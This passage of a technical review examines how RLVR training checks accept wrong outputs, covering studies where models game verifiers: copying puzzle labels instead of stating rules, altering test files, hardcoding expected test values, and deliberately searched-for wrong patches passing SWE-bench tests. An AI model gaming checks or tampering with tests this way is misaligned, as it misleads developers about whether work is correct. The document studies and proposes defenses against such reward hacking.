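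The measurement requires an outside judgment of correctness. Cai and colleagues estimated the false negative rate during training by sending a random sample of the rejected outputs to a small language model for a second opinion. This method cannot measure accepted errors, because those are among the outputs that passed. Moya and colleagues show that the information normally available during RLVR is not, in general, enough to detect accepted errors, so they propose audits of correctness.

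For a check that never rejects a correct output, auditing a sample of the passing outputs is enough. The sample gives an estimate of q. Together with the pass rate p, this gives the false positive rate:

pq / (pq + 1 − p)

A random sample of 100 passing outputs estimates q to within about 10 percentage points. Each arithmetic run produced 128,000 outputs, so ten audits of this size would cover less than 1% of them. The early audits should be close together, since the tolerance error had become dominant by about step 50.

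A rising false positive rate doesn't by itself show that training is doing harm. In the runs with occasional oracle steps, the rate usually reached 1 while accuracy recovered, because the few outputs that were still wrong all contained the trigger. The developer therefore also needs to track the share of all outputs that are correct, p(1 − q). The audited outputs also give the developer examples of accepted errors, which the rates don't. If most of these errors contain made-up program output, for example, the developer has found a likely trigger and can check whether it is spreading.

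## Whether training creates new accepted errors or selects existing ones

Before training on a partial check, a developer can sample outputs from the untrained model and have an oracle judge the ones that pass. This audit identifies wrong outputs that the check already accepts. If training selects errors, meaning that it rewards wrong outputs the model already produced, the audit also shows which ones will earn reward later. But training may instead create errors, so that kinds of wrong output that never appeared in the samples become common, and the audit would miss those.

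Whether training creates an accepted error or selects an existing one is a matter of degree, because a language model gives almost every text some probability. A "new" error is one that was too rare before training to be likely to appear in a sample of practical size. For example, an accepted error with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 0.16% chance of appearing in 16 samples, but a training run that generates a million outputs would produce it about 100 times and reward it each time.

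Two experiments from 2026 support opposite answers. In one, wrong programs that passed weak tests were present from the first training step and did not become more common. In the other, a model started to use a trick about halfway through training and then used it more and more.

### The same tasks with weak and strong tests

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, a preprint by Chuyifei Zhang, compares two test suites for MBPP, a set of short Python tasks. The original suite has about three tests per task, and the extended MBPP+ suite adds about 105. Zhang used GRPO to train two copies of the language model Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 of these tasks, rewarding one copy for passing the original tests and the other for passing the added ones. Zhang ran this comparison with five random seeds, and each training run lasted 400 steps.

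Zhang preregistered the main analysis, fixing the measurements and the criteria for success before collecting the data. It tested whether training on the weak tests would lower the model's accuracy by 1.5 points or more on 292 tasks it had not trained on, as judged by the extended tests. After 400 steps, the weak tests had done no measurable harm on these tasks. The models trained on the strong tests were ahead by 0.20 points, with an upper 95% confidence bound of 0.75 points. But the weak tests made the model look better on its training tasks, where its reward was 8.37 points higher than with the strong tests.

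The bound offers limited reassurance because training improved the models only slightly in both cases. Accuracy rose by 2.3 to 2.9 points on the unseen MBPP tasks and by about 1.7 points on HumanEval. A loss of 0.75 points would be about a third of the average gain.

About 15% of the programs that earned reward under the weak tests failed the extended ones. Some of these programs were correct but failed because the extended tests also have faults. In one task, the program must return the length of the longest run of capital letters in a text. The expected results came from a faulty reference solution, so the extended tests require 0 for "Aaa", where the right answer is 1.

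Zhang therefore audited all 2,821 of these programs from the Qwen runs under written rules, with a person making the final decisions. The audit found that 1,342 (47.6%) were truly wrong. The 95% interval is wide, from 36% to 61%, because the errors cluster on a few tasks. The other programs failed because of wrong expected results, inputs the task had ruled out, unclear task descriptions or time limits. By these figures, the accepted-error share q was about 7%. The result depends somewhat on judgment, since an earlier version of the rules classed 69% of the programs as wrong.

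### Evidence that training selected existing errors

The share of rewarded programs that failed the extended tests stayed flat throughout training, averaging 14.5% in the first quarter of the run and 15.2% in the last, a difference well within the noise. Training had opportunities to reinforce these programs. In 12% of the groups where at least one program passed the weak tests, every program that passed them failed the extended tests, so GRPO gave all of its positive advantage to such programs.

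An audit before training also predicted which tasks would have the most errors. Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and calculated what fraction of those passing the original tests failed the extended ones. Across 216 tasks, this fraction had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of programs rewarded during training that failed the extended tests. Adjusting for task difficulty barely changed the correlation. On the 77 tasks the audit flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extended tests, compared with 2.1% on the rest. Zhang estimated that repairing the tests for 18 tasks would remove about half of these failures, although some of the repairs would be to the extended tests.

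Zhang also looked for the same mistakes in untrained models. On 9 of the 11 tasks with the most persistent errors, the typical wrong result was at least as common among the untrained models' accepted errors as among the trained models'. On the task with the most errors, all 55 programs the audit had confirmed as wrong were different. A model that had learned a trick would probably have written the same program many times.

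An error that makes up 5% of the outputs on a task has a 44% chance of not appearing in a sample of 16 programs. During training, accepted errors turned up on 74 tasks that the audit had marked as clean, and Zhang attributes this to the small samples rather than to new errors. A clean audit of one task is therefore weak evidence that the task has no accepted errors, even though the audit as a whole predicted the pattern well.

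The audit predicted where wrong programs would earn reward, but it didn't reliably predict where accuracy would be lower. On unseen tasks with weak tests, the Qwen models trained on the weak suite did 1.6 points worse than those trained on the strong one. When Zhang repeated the experiment with a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, training on the weak suite gave results 1.4 points better than training on the strong one.

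The other results held up better. The correlation with the audit was 0.81 for the DeepSeek model and 0.70 for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Zhang then trained both for 800 steps, again with a preregistered analysis, and found no growth in the share of accepted errors. The evidence is solid for DeepSeek but not for Llama, where the test had a 63% chance of missing a rise of about four points. All three models are very small by current standards, the tasks need only a few lines of code, and the longer runs reused the same 250 tasks.

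### Larger models and longer tasks

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, report a similar result for a 9-billion-parameter model that repairs faults in real software projects. They first collected 1,854 different test-passing patches from the untrained model. At least 26.1% were accepted errors. Two language models judged each of these patches wrong, and running the code confirmed that the patch broke something that had worked before. The researchers could not determine whether another 37% were correct.

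The researchers then wrote new tests that caught about a quarter of the known accepted errors, and trained the model with and without them. On the tasks with new tests, the training reward was 13 points lower in the runs that used them. But when they applied the new tests to patches from the other runs, the reward fell by about as much. Both sets of models were therefore making these errors at a similar rate, and the lower reward came mostly from stricter scoring. Accuracy on unseen tasks did not change detectably over three seeds.

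This extends the MBPP finding to a larger model and much longer tasks, but it is a weak test of whether errors grow. Three-quarters of the known accepted errors still earned reward in both conditions, and the runs lasted only 80 steps.

*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17,861 software tasks and found that on 5,351 of them, a plausible wrong patch could earn full reward. Strengthening weak tests improved a 4-billion-parameter model's results on unseen tasks, even though its success rate on the training tasks fell. The comparison rests on single runs, as Zhang, Xu and colleagues point out. Lower accuracy after training with weak tests also doesn't show that training created new errors, because rewarding mistakes that a model already makes can slow its progress toward correct solutions.

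### A trick that spread during training

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models puzzles that describe some trains and their cars and label each train as eastbound or westbound. The model has to find a rule that explains the labels. A correct answer might be "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The check applies the model's rule to the trains in the puzzle and accepts it if every label comes out right. It doesn't compare the answer with a reference, because the same rule can be written in many ways.

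A model can pass this check by copying the labels, with an answer such as "train0 is eastbound, train3 is eastbound". The answer gives the right labels but contains no rule, so it is an accepted error. Helff and colleagues call such answers shortcuts and detect them with a method called isomorphic perturbation testing:

1. The model writes one answer to the original puzzle.
2. A program applies the answer to the original trains and confirms that it gives the right labels.
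3. The program renames every train and car, so that "train0" might become "t1". It leaves the colors, lengths and labels as they were.
4. The program applies the same answer, unchanged, to the renamed puzzle.

A rule about red cars passes both times because it doesn't mention any names, but a list of names fails the second time because the renamed puzzle has no "train0". The method needs only the model's answer, so outsiders can use it on commercial models. It also exposes lists disguised as rules. GPT-5 once wrote a rule whose condition was that a train have one of several specific cars, identified by name.

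Helff and colleagues gave 1,000 puzzles to each of 16 models or settings. The table shows results for the 250 hardest puzzles. The last column is q, calculated from the rounded accuracy figures. OpenAI does not publish full details of its training, so the entries for its models are the researchers' assumptions.

| Model | Trained with RLVR | Real rules | Shortcuts | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | presumably | 50% | 1 | about 1% |
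| GPT-5 Mini, high effort | presumably | 44% | 59 | about 35% |
| GPT-5 Mini, low effort | presumably | 8% | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | presumably | 3% | 184 | about 96% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | yes | 2% | 7 | about 60% |
| OLMo-3 32B | yes | 2% | 0 | 0% |
| Ministral-3 14B | no | 7% | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | presumably not | 1% | 0 | 0% |

The researchers found no shortcuts in the models they classed as trained without RLVR, and they conclude that the behavior is specific to RLVR. The division looks less clear on their *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard*, which had 56 entries by July 2026, counting some models more than once at different levels of reasoning effort. Thirty entries had no shortcuts, including strong reasoning models such as Gemini 3 Flash and GLM-4.7, which were probably also trained with some form of RLVR. Only ten entries had more than five shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles, and nine of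 those were OpenAI models. RLVR alone is therefore not enough to produce the behavior, though it may be necessary.

The leaderboard also gives mixed evidence for the claim that shortcuts increase with reasoning effort. For GPT-5 Mini, the number of shortcuts rose from 0 at low effort to 32 at medium and 83 at high. For GPT-OSS 120B, an open OpenAI model, it rose from 4 at low effort to 57 at medium, then fell to 11 at high.

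A controlled experiment provides stronger evidence. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on the puzzles for about 500 steps. They rewarded one copy using the original check and the other using the check on renamed puzzles. In the first run, the model's scores on the two checks rose together until about step 250, then the score on the original check kept rising while the score on renamed puzzles leveled off. By the end, the difference was about 3.5 points out of 10. In the second run, it stayed near zero. Since only the check differed, the weak check very probably caused the shortcuts, although there was only one run of each kind.

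The experiment doesn't show how rare the trick was at the start, because the researchers don't report a large sample from the model before training. They tested the released OLMo-3 7B, which its developers had trained further with RLVR. It used no shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles, which suggests an average rate below about 0.3%. A small audit of the model before training would probably also have found none.

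### What could explain the difference

No experiment has isolated why accepted errors stayed flat in one case and spread in the other. The explanations below are inferences from studies that differ in many ways.

Model scale alone is not a convincing explanation. Training with weaker tests made no detectable difference to the 9-billion-parameter coding agent, but the smaller OLMo model learned to copy labels. Among the GPT-5 models, the smallest used the trick most. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, also declines to infer a general effect of scale from differences between models. Scale might still affect how much harm weak tests do. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) reports that Qwen3-32B did better on new programming problems after training with tests that were better at distinguishing faulty programs,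 but this result doesn't show where the errors came from.

The length of training has more support as an explanation, because a rare accepted error needs time to become common. In the three-output model from the section on optimization, suppose almost nothing passes except one rare accepted error. Its probability x then grows at a rate proportional to x², so an error that starts ten times rarer takes about ten times as long to become common. A plot of x looks flat for most of that time and then rises steeply. The sudden change at step 250 in the OLMo experiment has roughly this shape.

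Other training runs also show late changes. OLMo-3.1 32B, which had more RLVR than OLMo-3 32B, produced 13 shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles, while the earlier model produced none. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a fine-tuned language model judged mathematics answers during training. The reward matched GPT-4o's judgments for about 450 steps and then rose above them, which didn't happen with a rule-based checker. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports that test accuracy dropped suddenly midway through training after the developers mixed in problems with weak tests. The added problems were unfiltered, so other faults in them may have contributed to the drop.

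*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, a version trained further with reinforcement learning. According to *EvalSafetyGap*, DeepSeek-V3 exploited weaknesses in the benchmark's tasks 0.6% of the time, and R1-Zero did so 13.9% of the time. This suggests that reinforcement learning can make rare exploits much more common, though the comparison covers only one pair of models.

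But length can't be the whole explanation either. Accepted errors on MBPP were still flat after 800 steps, well past the point at which the OLMo model had begun to copy labels. (The comparison is rough, since a step in one experiment may involve far more outputs than a step in the other.)

The best-fitting explanation is that the trick in the puzzles passes on every task, because the labels are in the prompt and copying them always works. A wrong MBPP program usually passes because of a gap in that task's tests, so learning to write it adds little reward on other tasks. In the earlier calculation for shared tricks, an error that passes on 999 tasks can spread from as little as 0.1% of the accepted outputs, while an error that passes on only one task has to start above one half. On the flagged MBPP tasks, errors made up 45.9% of the accepted outputs on average, just under that threshold. The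 match may be partly coincidence, because the calculation assumes that correct solutions don't carry over between tasks.

Difficulty probably matters too. Of the 498 shortcuts that Helff and colleagues counted across all models, 458 were on the harder half of the puzzles. When a model can't find a puzzle's rule, listing the labels is the only way it can pass, so training on that puzzle rewards only the shortcut.

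Training can reinforce a trick only if the model tries it at some point, even if the trick works everywhere. In *Countdown-Code*, a model with 3 billion parameters learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. A 7-billion-parameter model from the same family began to cheat only after fine-tuning on examples of cheating, and then did so in up to 96% of its attempts. The larger model altered the test file, as its examples had shown, while the smaller one changed the problem. Some of this is tampering rather than use of a gap in the check, but the results suggest that a few examples in the training data can introduce an error that the model would not have found otherwise, and that training can then select.

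### An experiment that would decide it

A direct test would vary whether puzzles share the same accepted error while keeping the errors' starting frequency the same. The train puzzles are suitable because an exact check for copied labels already exists. In one condition, the check would accept a list of labels on every puzzle. In the other, it would accept a different wrong rule on each puzzle, chosen so that the untrained model produces it about as often as it produces lists. Researchers would train models of several sizes under both conditions, for a few hundred steps and for several thousand, with at least five seeds each.

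Before training, researchers would draw a large sample from each model, sort the accepted errors into kinds and publish the list. They would need about 30,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing an error with a probability of 1 in 10,000. If the error is a trick that works on all the puzzles, those samples could be spread across the whole set. An error specific to one puzzle would need that many samples on that puzzle alone, so looking for it would be practical only if it started out more frequent.

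If training only selects errors, nearly all the accepted errors at the end would be of kinds on the list, and they would occur mostly on tasks where the samples already contained them. If training creates errors, a growing share would be of kinds not on the list. If sharing is the cause, lists of labels would become more common at every model size, but errors specific to one puzzle would not. If both kinds became more common only in larger models or only in longer runs, model size or run length would be the better explanation.

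The full experiment would take a lot of compute, since 500 steps with the 7-billion-parameter model took 64 high-end processors about two days. A smaller first step would be to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the puzzles for 400 steps, as in the MBPP experiment. If it learned to copy labels, that would show that a shared trick can spread without a larger model or a longer run. If it didn't, the result would be harder to interpret, because a model that small might never have produced a list in the first place.

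## Whether the gap can be closed without rejecting correct outputs

A developer who finds wrong outputs that pass a check can add conditions until the check rejects them. This does no harm if all correct outputs meet the added conditions. If some don't, the check becomes more sound but less complete.

A condition added to remove wrong outputs can easily reject correct ones too. In the sorting example with the input [3, 1, 2], a check for three items in order accepts [1, 2, 3] and nine wrong lists, such as [2, 2, 2]. All nine contain a repeated value, so a rule against repeated values would reject them all. But the rule would also reject [1, 3, 3], which is the correct output for the input [3, 1, 3]. A developer who tested the rule only on the first input would think it had closed the gap without rejecting correct outputs.

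### Tests that reject correct solutions

The tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, contain many such conditions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 issues that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each issue, and they found serious faults in the tests or the description for 59.4% of the 138.

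In 35.5% of the audited issues, the tests enforced details of one particular solution. For example, one issue asked a diagram tool to read type hints, which state what kind of value each variable in a program holds. The tests imported a function named "get_annotation", which the issue never mentioned, so a working solution with a different function name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behavior that the description left out. For example, the developers of a mathematics library fixed three problems in one change, and the benchmark's description covered only one of them, but its tests covered all three. A further 5.1% had other faults.

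OpenAI audited issues that o3 often failed, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. The faulty issues it found make up about 16% of the full set, and there may be more among the issues it didn't audit.

An unnecessary condition in a test can also reward prior knowledge of the answer instead of skill. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter, "edit_only", that wasn't in the task description. The model's reasoning included the parameter and the software version that introduced it, which suggests the model had seen the real code change during training. The tests would have rejected a correct solution from a model without that knowledge.

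The same benchmark can contain tests that reject correct outputs and tests that pass wrong ones. OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks were broken. Some tests were too strict. For 9.4% of the tasks, the problem human reviewers named most often was that the tests covered too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. Making all the tests stricter would help with these tasks but make the overly strict tests worse.

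### Searching for wrong patches that pass

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) looked for wrong patches that pass the tests of SWE-bench Verified. The main audit covered 49 tasks from two projects. A language model received the issue, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference patch (the project developers' fix), and proposed up to three patches meant to pass the tests without solving the issue.

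Some of these patches might be correct by accident, so Rajan compared every passing patch with the reference patch, first as text and then by running both. Another model wrote a script that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. Rajan classified a task as hackable if at least one passing patch gave a different result from the reference patch.

With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 25 of 127 patches passed, on 14 tasks. On three of these tasks, only copies of the reference patch passed. The other 11, or 22.4% of all 49 tasks, were hackable. One wrong patch changed the program's behavior only when the program ran inside two particular test functions. Another always returned the word "memoryview" because that was the test's expected result.

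A stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, found many more hackable tasks. It hacked an average of 57.8% of the tasks per run over three runs, and 35 of the 49 (71%) in at least one run. The tests had not changed, so a single attack gives only a lower limit on how many tasks have a gap.

These percentages depend on how strictly one defines a wrong patch, because a patch that behaves differently from the reference may be a valid alternative. If only differences on inputs that the issue describes count, the rates fall to 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5. The attackers could also see part of the reference patch, which a model in training could not. Without that part, Sonnet 5.5's rate fell from 57.8% to 32.0%, and 28 of its 91 passing patches were the reference patch. The model may have remembered them from training, or the correct fix may have been the shortest way to pass.

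Models that are trying to solve the task produce wrong patches much less often. Rajan examined 873 patches that the developers of SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model, had kept as training data because they passed the tests. Each patch differed textually from the reference patch, and 19.4% behaved differently from it on a case described in the issue. A language model reviewed these differences in behavior and judged 6.9% of the 873 patches to be wrong. That figure ranged from 6.4% to 10.5% depending on how Rajan combined the model's verdicts with those of a second model. No person checked the verdicts. On the leaderboard of DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, three model reviews confirmed only 12 of 1,344 passing patches as wrong.

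The share of hackable tasks is therefore a poor estimate of the accepted-error share q. It measures how often a deliberate search can find a wrong output that passes, which matters for training if the model starts to search in the same way.

### Repairing the tests

Repairing a hackable task requires a test that the wrong patch fails and correct patches pass. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write such tests for 11 tasks, 8 of which were hackable. The other three were the tasks where only copies of the reference patch had passed. In one version of the procedure, a program ran each new test on the reference patch and discarded the test if the patch failed. A language model then judged whether the remaining tests would block the wrong patches.

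Of the 105 new tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) were faulty and failed on the reference patch. One imported code from the wrong place, and another expected a function to decode text that it was meant to encode. If these tests had been used without first being tried on the reference patch, they would have rejected a known correct solution.

The judge was also unreliable. Across four versions of the procedure, it approved 92 tests as blocking a wrong patch. Running the tests settled 61 of these verdicts, 30 of which were wrong. In 14 cases the test failed on the reference patch, and in 16 cases both patches passed, so the test did not block the wrong one. Even when the procedure had already discarded tests that failed on the reference patch, the judge was wrong in 16 of 42 cases (38%).

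In the version without the trial, the judge's verdicts implied that 7 of the 8 hackable tasks were repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. The version with the trial repaired two, but it is a poor comparison because a file mix-up caused the model to write most of its tests against the wrong patches. The first version of Rajan's paper reported that 9 of 11 tasks were repaired, a figure that Gupta and Joshi repeat in their survey. That count relied on the judge and included tasks that had never needed repair.

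Repairs worked better when every case was decided by running the tests. Rajan later confirmed 324 wrong patches in the same model's training data. For 290 of them, a language model wrote a test that the reference patch passed and the wrong patch failed.

Even these repairs don't guarantee that every correct solution will pass, because the reference patch is only one correct solution. Trying the tests on the reference patch wouldn't expose the test that required the name "get_annotation", because the patch contains a function with that name. The trial is therefore also a partial check, in this case on the tests. A developer could strengthen it by collecting several different correct solutions and discarding any test that rejects one of them.

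The repairs also block only the wrong patches that someone has found. The maintainers of SWE-Bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks, or about 50 minutes per task. Rajan then attacked 100 tasks from the repaired version and found wrong patches that passed on 23 of them. In one of these patches, a security option rejected only the two dangerous inputs used in the tests.

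Finding the right inputs is harder than running more of them. In a preliminary experiment in *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used test inputs to choose among 64 programs for each problem, favoring those whose results agreed with the largest group. On problems from the USA Computing Olympiad, 16 inputs from the official tests led to much better choices than 64 random inputs.

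Ma and colleagues then trained a model to look at two programs and search for an input on which their results differ. With up to 512 inputs per problem, random inputs raised accuracy on the Olympiad problems from 62.8% to 70.2%, and the trained model's inputs raised it to 74.5%. The method also exposed a wrong program that had passed a benchmark's tests. The task was to remove neighboring pairs of numbers from a list for the highest total score. On one new input, the wrong program returned 167 because it ignored the rule that the numbers must be neighbors, while another program the benchmark had accepted returned 159.

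Comparing the outputs of several programs requires no expected result, so it avoids the problem of wrong expected results. If a problem has exactly one right answer and the programs disagree, at least one of them is wrong. If it has several right answers, the programs may all be correct, and counting a disagreement as a failure would reject a correct output. The method also misses any mistake that all the programs share.

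Adding tests is a good way to cover missing inputs, though it takes minutes to hours of work per task and some additional computing for every output. The tests still miss inputs that nobody has tried, and they don't check qualities, such as readability, that running a program doesn't reveal.

Tightening some tolerances requires someone who knows the field to decide what counts as correct. Rajan took reference outputs from 40 scientific tasks, damaged them in known ways and ran them through the graders. One grader accepted a reconstructed map after Rajan had multiplied every value by 1.34. A stricter limit would reject that map but might also reject maps from legitimate methods that tend to underestimate the values.

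### Combining two checks

A developer can require outputs to pass a second check instead of adding tests to the first. This helps more when the second check rejects more of the wrong outputs that the first accepts.

Suppose 20% of a model's outputs are correct, and each check accepts 95% of correct outputs and 20% of wrong ones. With one check, 19% of all outputs are correct and accepted, and 16% are wrong and accepted. The precision (1 − q), the share of accepted outputs that are correct, is 19/35, or 54%.

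If the checks make independent errors, both accept a wrong output 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2) and a correct output about 90% of the time, which raises precision to 85%. But if they accept exactly the same wrong outputs, the second check rejects no additional wrong outputs and still rejects some correct ones, so precision falls slightly, to 53%.

The table lists some other ways of combining such checks, with all errors assumed to be independent except in the row where the checks accept the same wrong outputs.

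| Rule for accepting an output | Correct outputs rejected | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| One check accepts it | 5% | 54% |
| At least one of two checks accepts it | 0.3% | 41% |
| Both of two checks accept it | 10% | 85% |
| Both of two checks accept it, and they accept the same wrong outputs | 10% | 53% |
| At least two of three checks accept it | 0.7% | 70% |
| All five of five checks accept it | 23% | 99.8% |

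Requiring outputs to pass five independent checks almost closes the gap but rejects nearly a quarter of the correct ones. A majority vote among three independent checks accepts fewer wrong outputs and rejects fewer correct ones than a single check does. Both error rates can fall because independent checks add information, whereas making one check stricter or looser usually lowers one error rate and raises the other.

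Real checks are often far from independent. Gupta and Joshi report that the verdicts of nine leading language models used as judges contained about as much information as two independent votes. In one study, combining the votes differently to correct for this closed at most 11% of the difference from independent voting. Two test suites by the same author probably have the same problem, because inputs the author overlooked in one are likely to be missing from the other.

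Checks of different kinds are more likely to make different errors. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, showing that a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model judging the same kind of answers accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones. Requiring both to accept an answer would not help here, because the rule-based checker already rejected every wrong answer.

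A model can help more by rechecking only the answers that a rule-based checker rejects. TinyV does this with a small language model, which improved accuracy after training by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step about 6% slower. Another hybrid method gained 2.3 points but took 25.7% more training time. Rechecking adds the risk of accepting a wrong answer, and Gupta and Joshi note that TinyV's false positive rate is unreported.

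A developer can estimate how many wrong outputs a second check would catch, and how many correct ones it would reject, by running it on a sample of outputs that passed the first check and that an oracle has labeled. Combining the two checks does not cover conditions that neither one tests. For example, neither a test suite nor a type checker tests whether a program's documentation is accurate.

### Formal specifications

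A proof covers every input, so it can close a gap that no finite test suite could. But it doesn't check conditions that the formal statement omits or distorts, as the faults in Lean benchmarks showed. Some requirements, such as clear documentation, are very hard to state formally.

Automatic translation weakens the guarantee. Gupta and Joshi describe a system that translates a model's answers into formal statements and tries to prove them. Only 84.5% of the answers it accepted were correct, so q was 15.5%. The system was still useful for training. When it checked a model's most common answer, one trained model averaged 35.40 on nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 for training on the true answers.

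Requiring a proof can also reject a program that gives the right result on every input, if the model can't find a proof. Even a check based on a perfect specification can therefore reject many correct programs. This problem should shrink as models get better at writing proofs, but that improvement won't fix a specification that omits a condition.

The main drawback is the time experts need to write the statement and confirm that it matches the task. That time is easiest to justify when one statement applies to many outputs. For instance, a correct specification of sorting can check millions of attempts to write a sorting function. But most software issues would each need a new specification, which could take longer to write than the fix.

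### What the training record cannot reveal

All these remedies add new information about correctness. It would take less work to search the data that training already produces for signs that the check has accepted wrong outputs. But Moya and colleagues prove that this data alone cannot guarantee that a developer will detect such errors, no matter how much of it the developer collects.

The argument applies to a fixed check that never rejects a correct output. The training record includes every prompt, output and verdict, along with the model's parameters, probabilities and gradients throughout training, but no other information about correctness.

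Suppose two developers train the same model with the same prompts, tests and random choices. The first counts a program as correct if it passes the tests, so no program she considers wrong can pass. The second also requires readable code, which the tests don't check, and half of the programs that pass are unreadable. Training uses only the test results, so both runs have identical outputs, rewards and updates at every step, but q is 0% for the first developer and 50% for the second.

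Proposition 4.1 states that a program reading only the record must give the same answer in both cases. If it raises an alarm, the alarm is false for the first developer, and if it doesn't, it misses the second developer's errors. A program that makes random choices is as likely to raise a false alarm for the first developer as it is to detect the second developer's errors.

Knowing that accepted errors exist doesn't help to identify them. Any output that passed is correct under one definition of correctness and wrong under another, and both definitions can fit the record. By Proposition 4.2, any method that labels outputs from the record alone mislabels that output at least half the time under some definition under which some accepted outputs are wrong.

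Proposition 4.3 also rules out a guarantee of reducing the errors without identifying them. Suppose a change to training makes group A of the accepted outputs less common and group B more common. The change helps if A contains the errors and B the correct outputs, but the record fits the reverse equally well, and then the change does harm. The same argument applies to penalties that keep a model close to its starting point, since they use no information about correctness.

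Despite these results, someone who understands the task may still find accepted errors by reading the outputs, because they have information that is not in the verdicts. The test that renames the trains in a puzzle works because its designers knew that a real rule doesn't depend on the names. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that such knowledge can rule out some definitions of correctness, in which case their proofs no longer apply. The proofs still apply to a developer who watches only the reward, the gradients and other training statistics.

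### Correcting training with audited outputs

An audit of the outputs that passed supplies the missing information. A developer can use the audit's labels to measure q and also to change training. Moya and colleagues propose one such change, called projected audit correction, to make accepted errors less common.

The obvious correction is to adjust the model's parameters in the direction that lowers the probability of the audited errors fastest. But correct outputs depend on the same parameters, so this can make them less common too. Moya and colleagues therefore remove the part of the adjustment that would change how fast acceptance is rising:

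correction = −λ × (part of the gradient of the audited errors' probability that is perpendicular to the reward gradient)

Here λ sets the strength of the correction. Accepted outputs are either correct or wrong, so if the correction lowers the share of wrong outputs without changing total acceptance, it must raise the share of correct ones by the same amount.

Theorem 5.1 gives conditions under which this works. If the audits cover every accepted error that the model can produce, and the correction is stronger than the pressure from the reward toward errors, accepted errors become less common and correct outputs more common. The theorem also limits the accepted-error share at time t:

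q(t) ≤ q(0)e^(−λκt) + (D/4λκ)(1 − e^(−λκt))

D is an upper limit on the pressure toward errors, and κ measures how effective the correction is at its weakest point in training. The first term of the bound shrinks with time, while the second approaches D/4λκ. The bound doesn't guarantee anything lower than that unless the developer makes the correction stronger.

For example, suppose q starts at one third, D is 0.4 and λκ is 1. The limit on q falls to about 11% by time 3 and approaches 10%. Doubling λ would halve the final limit to 5%. But if D were 4 and λκ were still 1, the limit would approach 100%, so it would guarantee nothing about q.

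Moya and colleagues tested the correction with a language model and in a simulation that used a small neural network. In the simulation, the correction without projection lowered the probability of audited errors but at first also made correct outputs less common. The projected correction, which removes the part that affects acceptance, reduced errors and made correct outputs more common.

After ordinary training, the language model had learned to copy a misleading hint when replacing digits, and 2.2% of its outputs on test prompts were correct. With the correction and an audit of every accepted output, 97.2% were correct. When the researchers audited each accepted output with a probability of one quarter, 95.2% were still correct. These figures are averages over five runs.

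This result is much better than what occasional steps with an exact check achieved against the "python" trick, but the two experiments used different models and tasks. The digit task also suits audits unusually well because the same trick passed on every prompt, so labeling a few copied hints probably trained the model to avoid the rest. If the check accepted a different error on each task, auditing one task in four would be less likely to help with the other three.

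Audits can't cover every error that a language model might produce, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply directly. Partial audits still work if making the audited errors rarer also makes the others rarer. A developer can estimate the full correction from a random sample by weighting each audited error by one divided by its chance of selection. With a 1% sample, each audited error counts a hundred times, so a few unusual outputs can push an update in the wrong direction. The theory also assumes that the check never rejects a correct output, so its guarantee may fail with a real check that sometimes does.

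Auditing a quarter of the passing outputs by hand is slow. The arithmetic experiments described earlier produced 128,000 outputs per run. If nearly all passed and each audit took one minute, auditing a quarter would take more than 500 hours. Measuring q takes far less time. Checking 300 randomly chosen passing outputs would take about five hours, and if none contained errors, q would be below 1% with 95% confidence. These audits don't reject any correct outputs because they add no condition to the check, but they also leave the gap open, so the developer must still decide what to do about any errors found.

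Language models make audits much cheaper. Rajan's audit of 400 rewarded outputs from another set of training data cost $2.51 and found 9 wrong fixes among the 384 it could classify. But a model's judgment is also a partial check, and METR's study of maintainers showed that human reviewers disagree with one another too. If auditors mark correct outputs as wrong, the correction trains the model to avoid those outputs. A developer who can afford only a few audits may therefore do better to use them to find the most common error the check accepts, add a necessary condition that excludes it, and test that condition on several different correct solutions.
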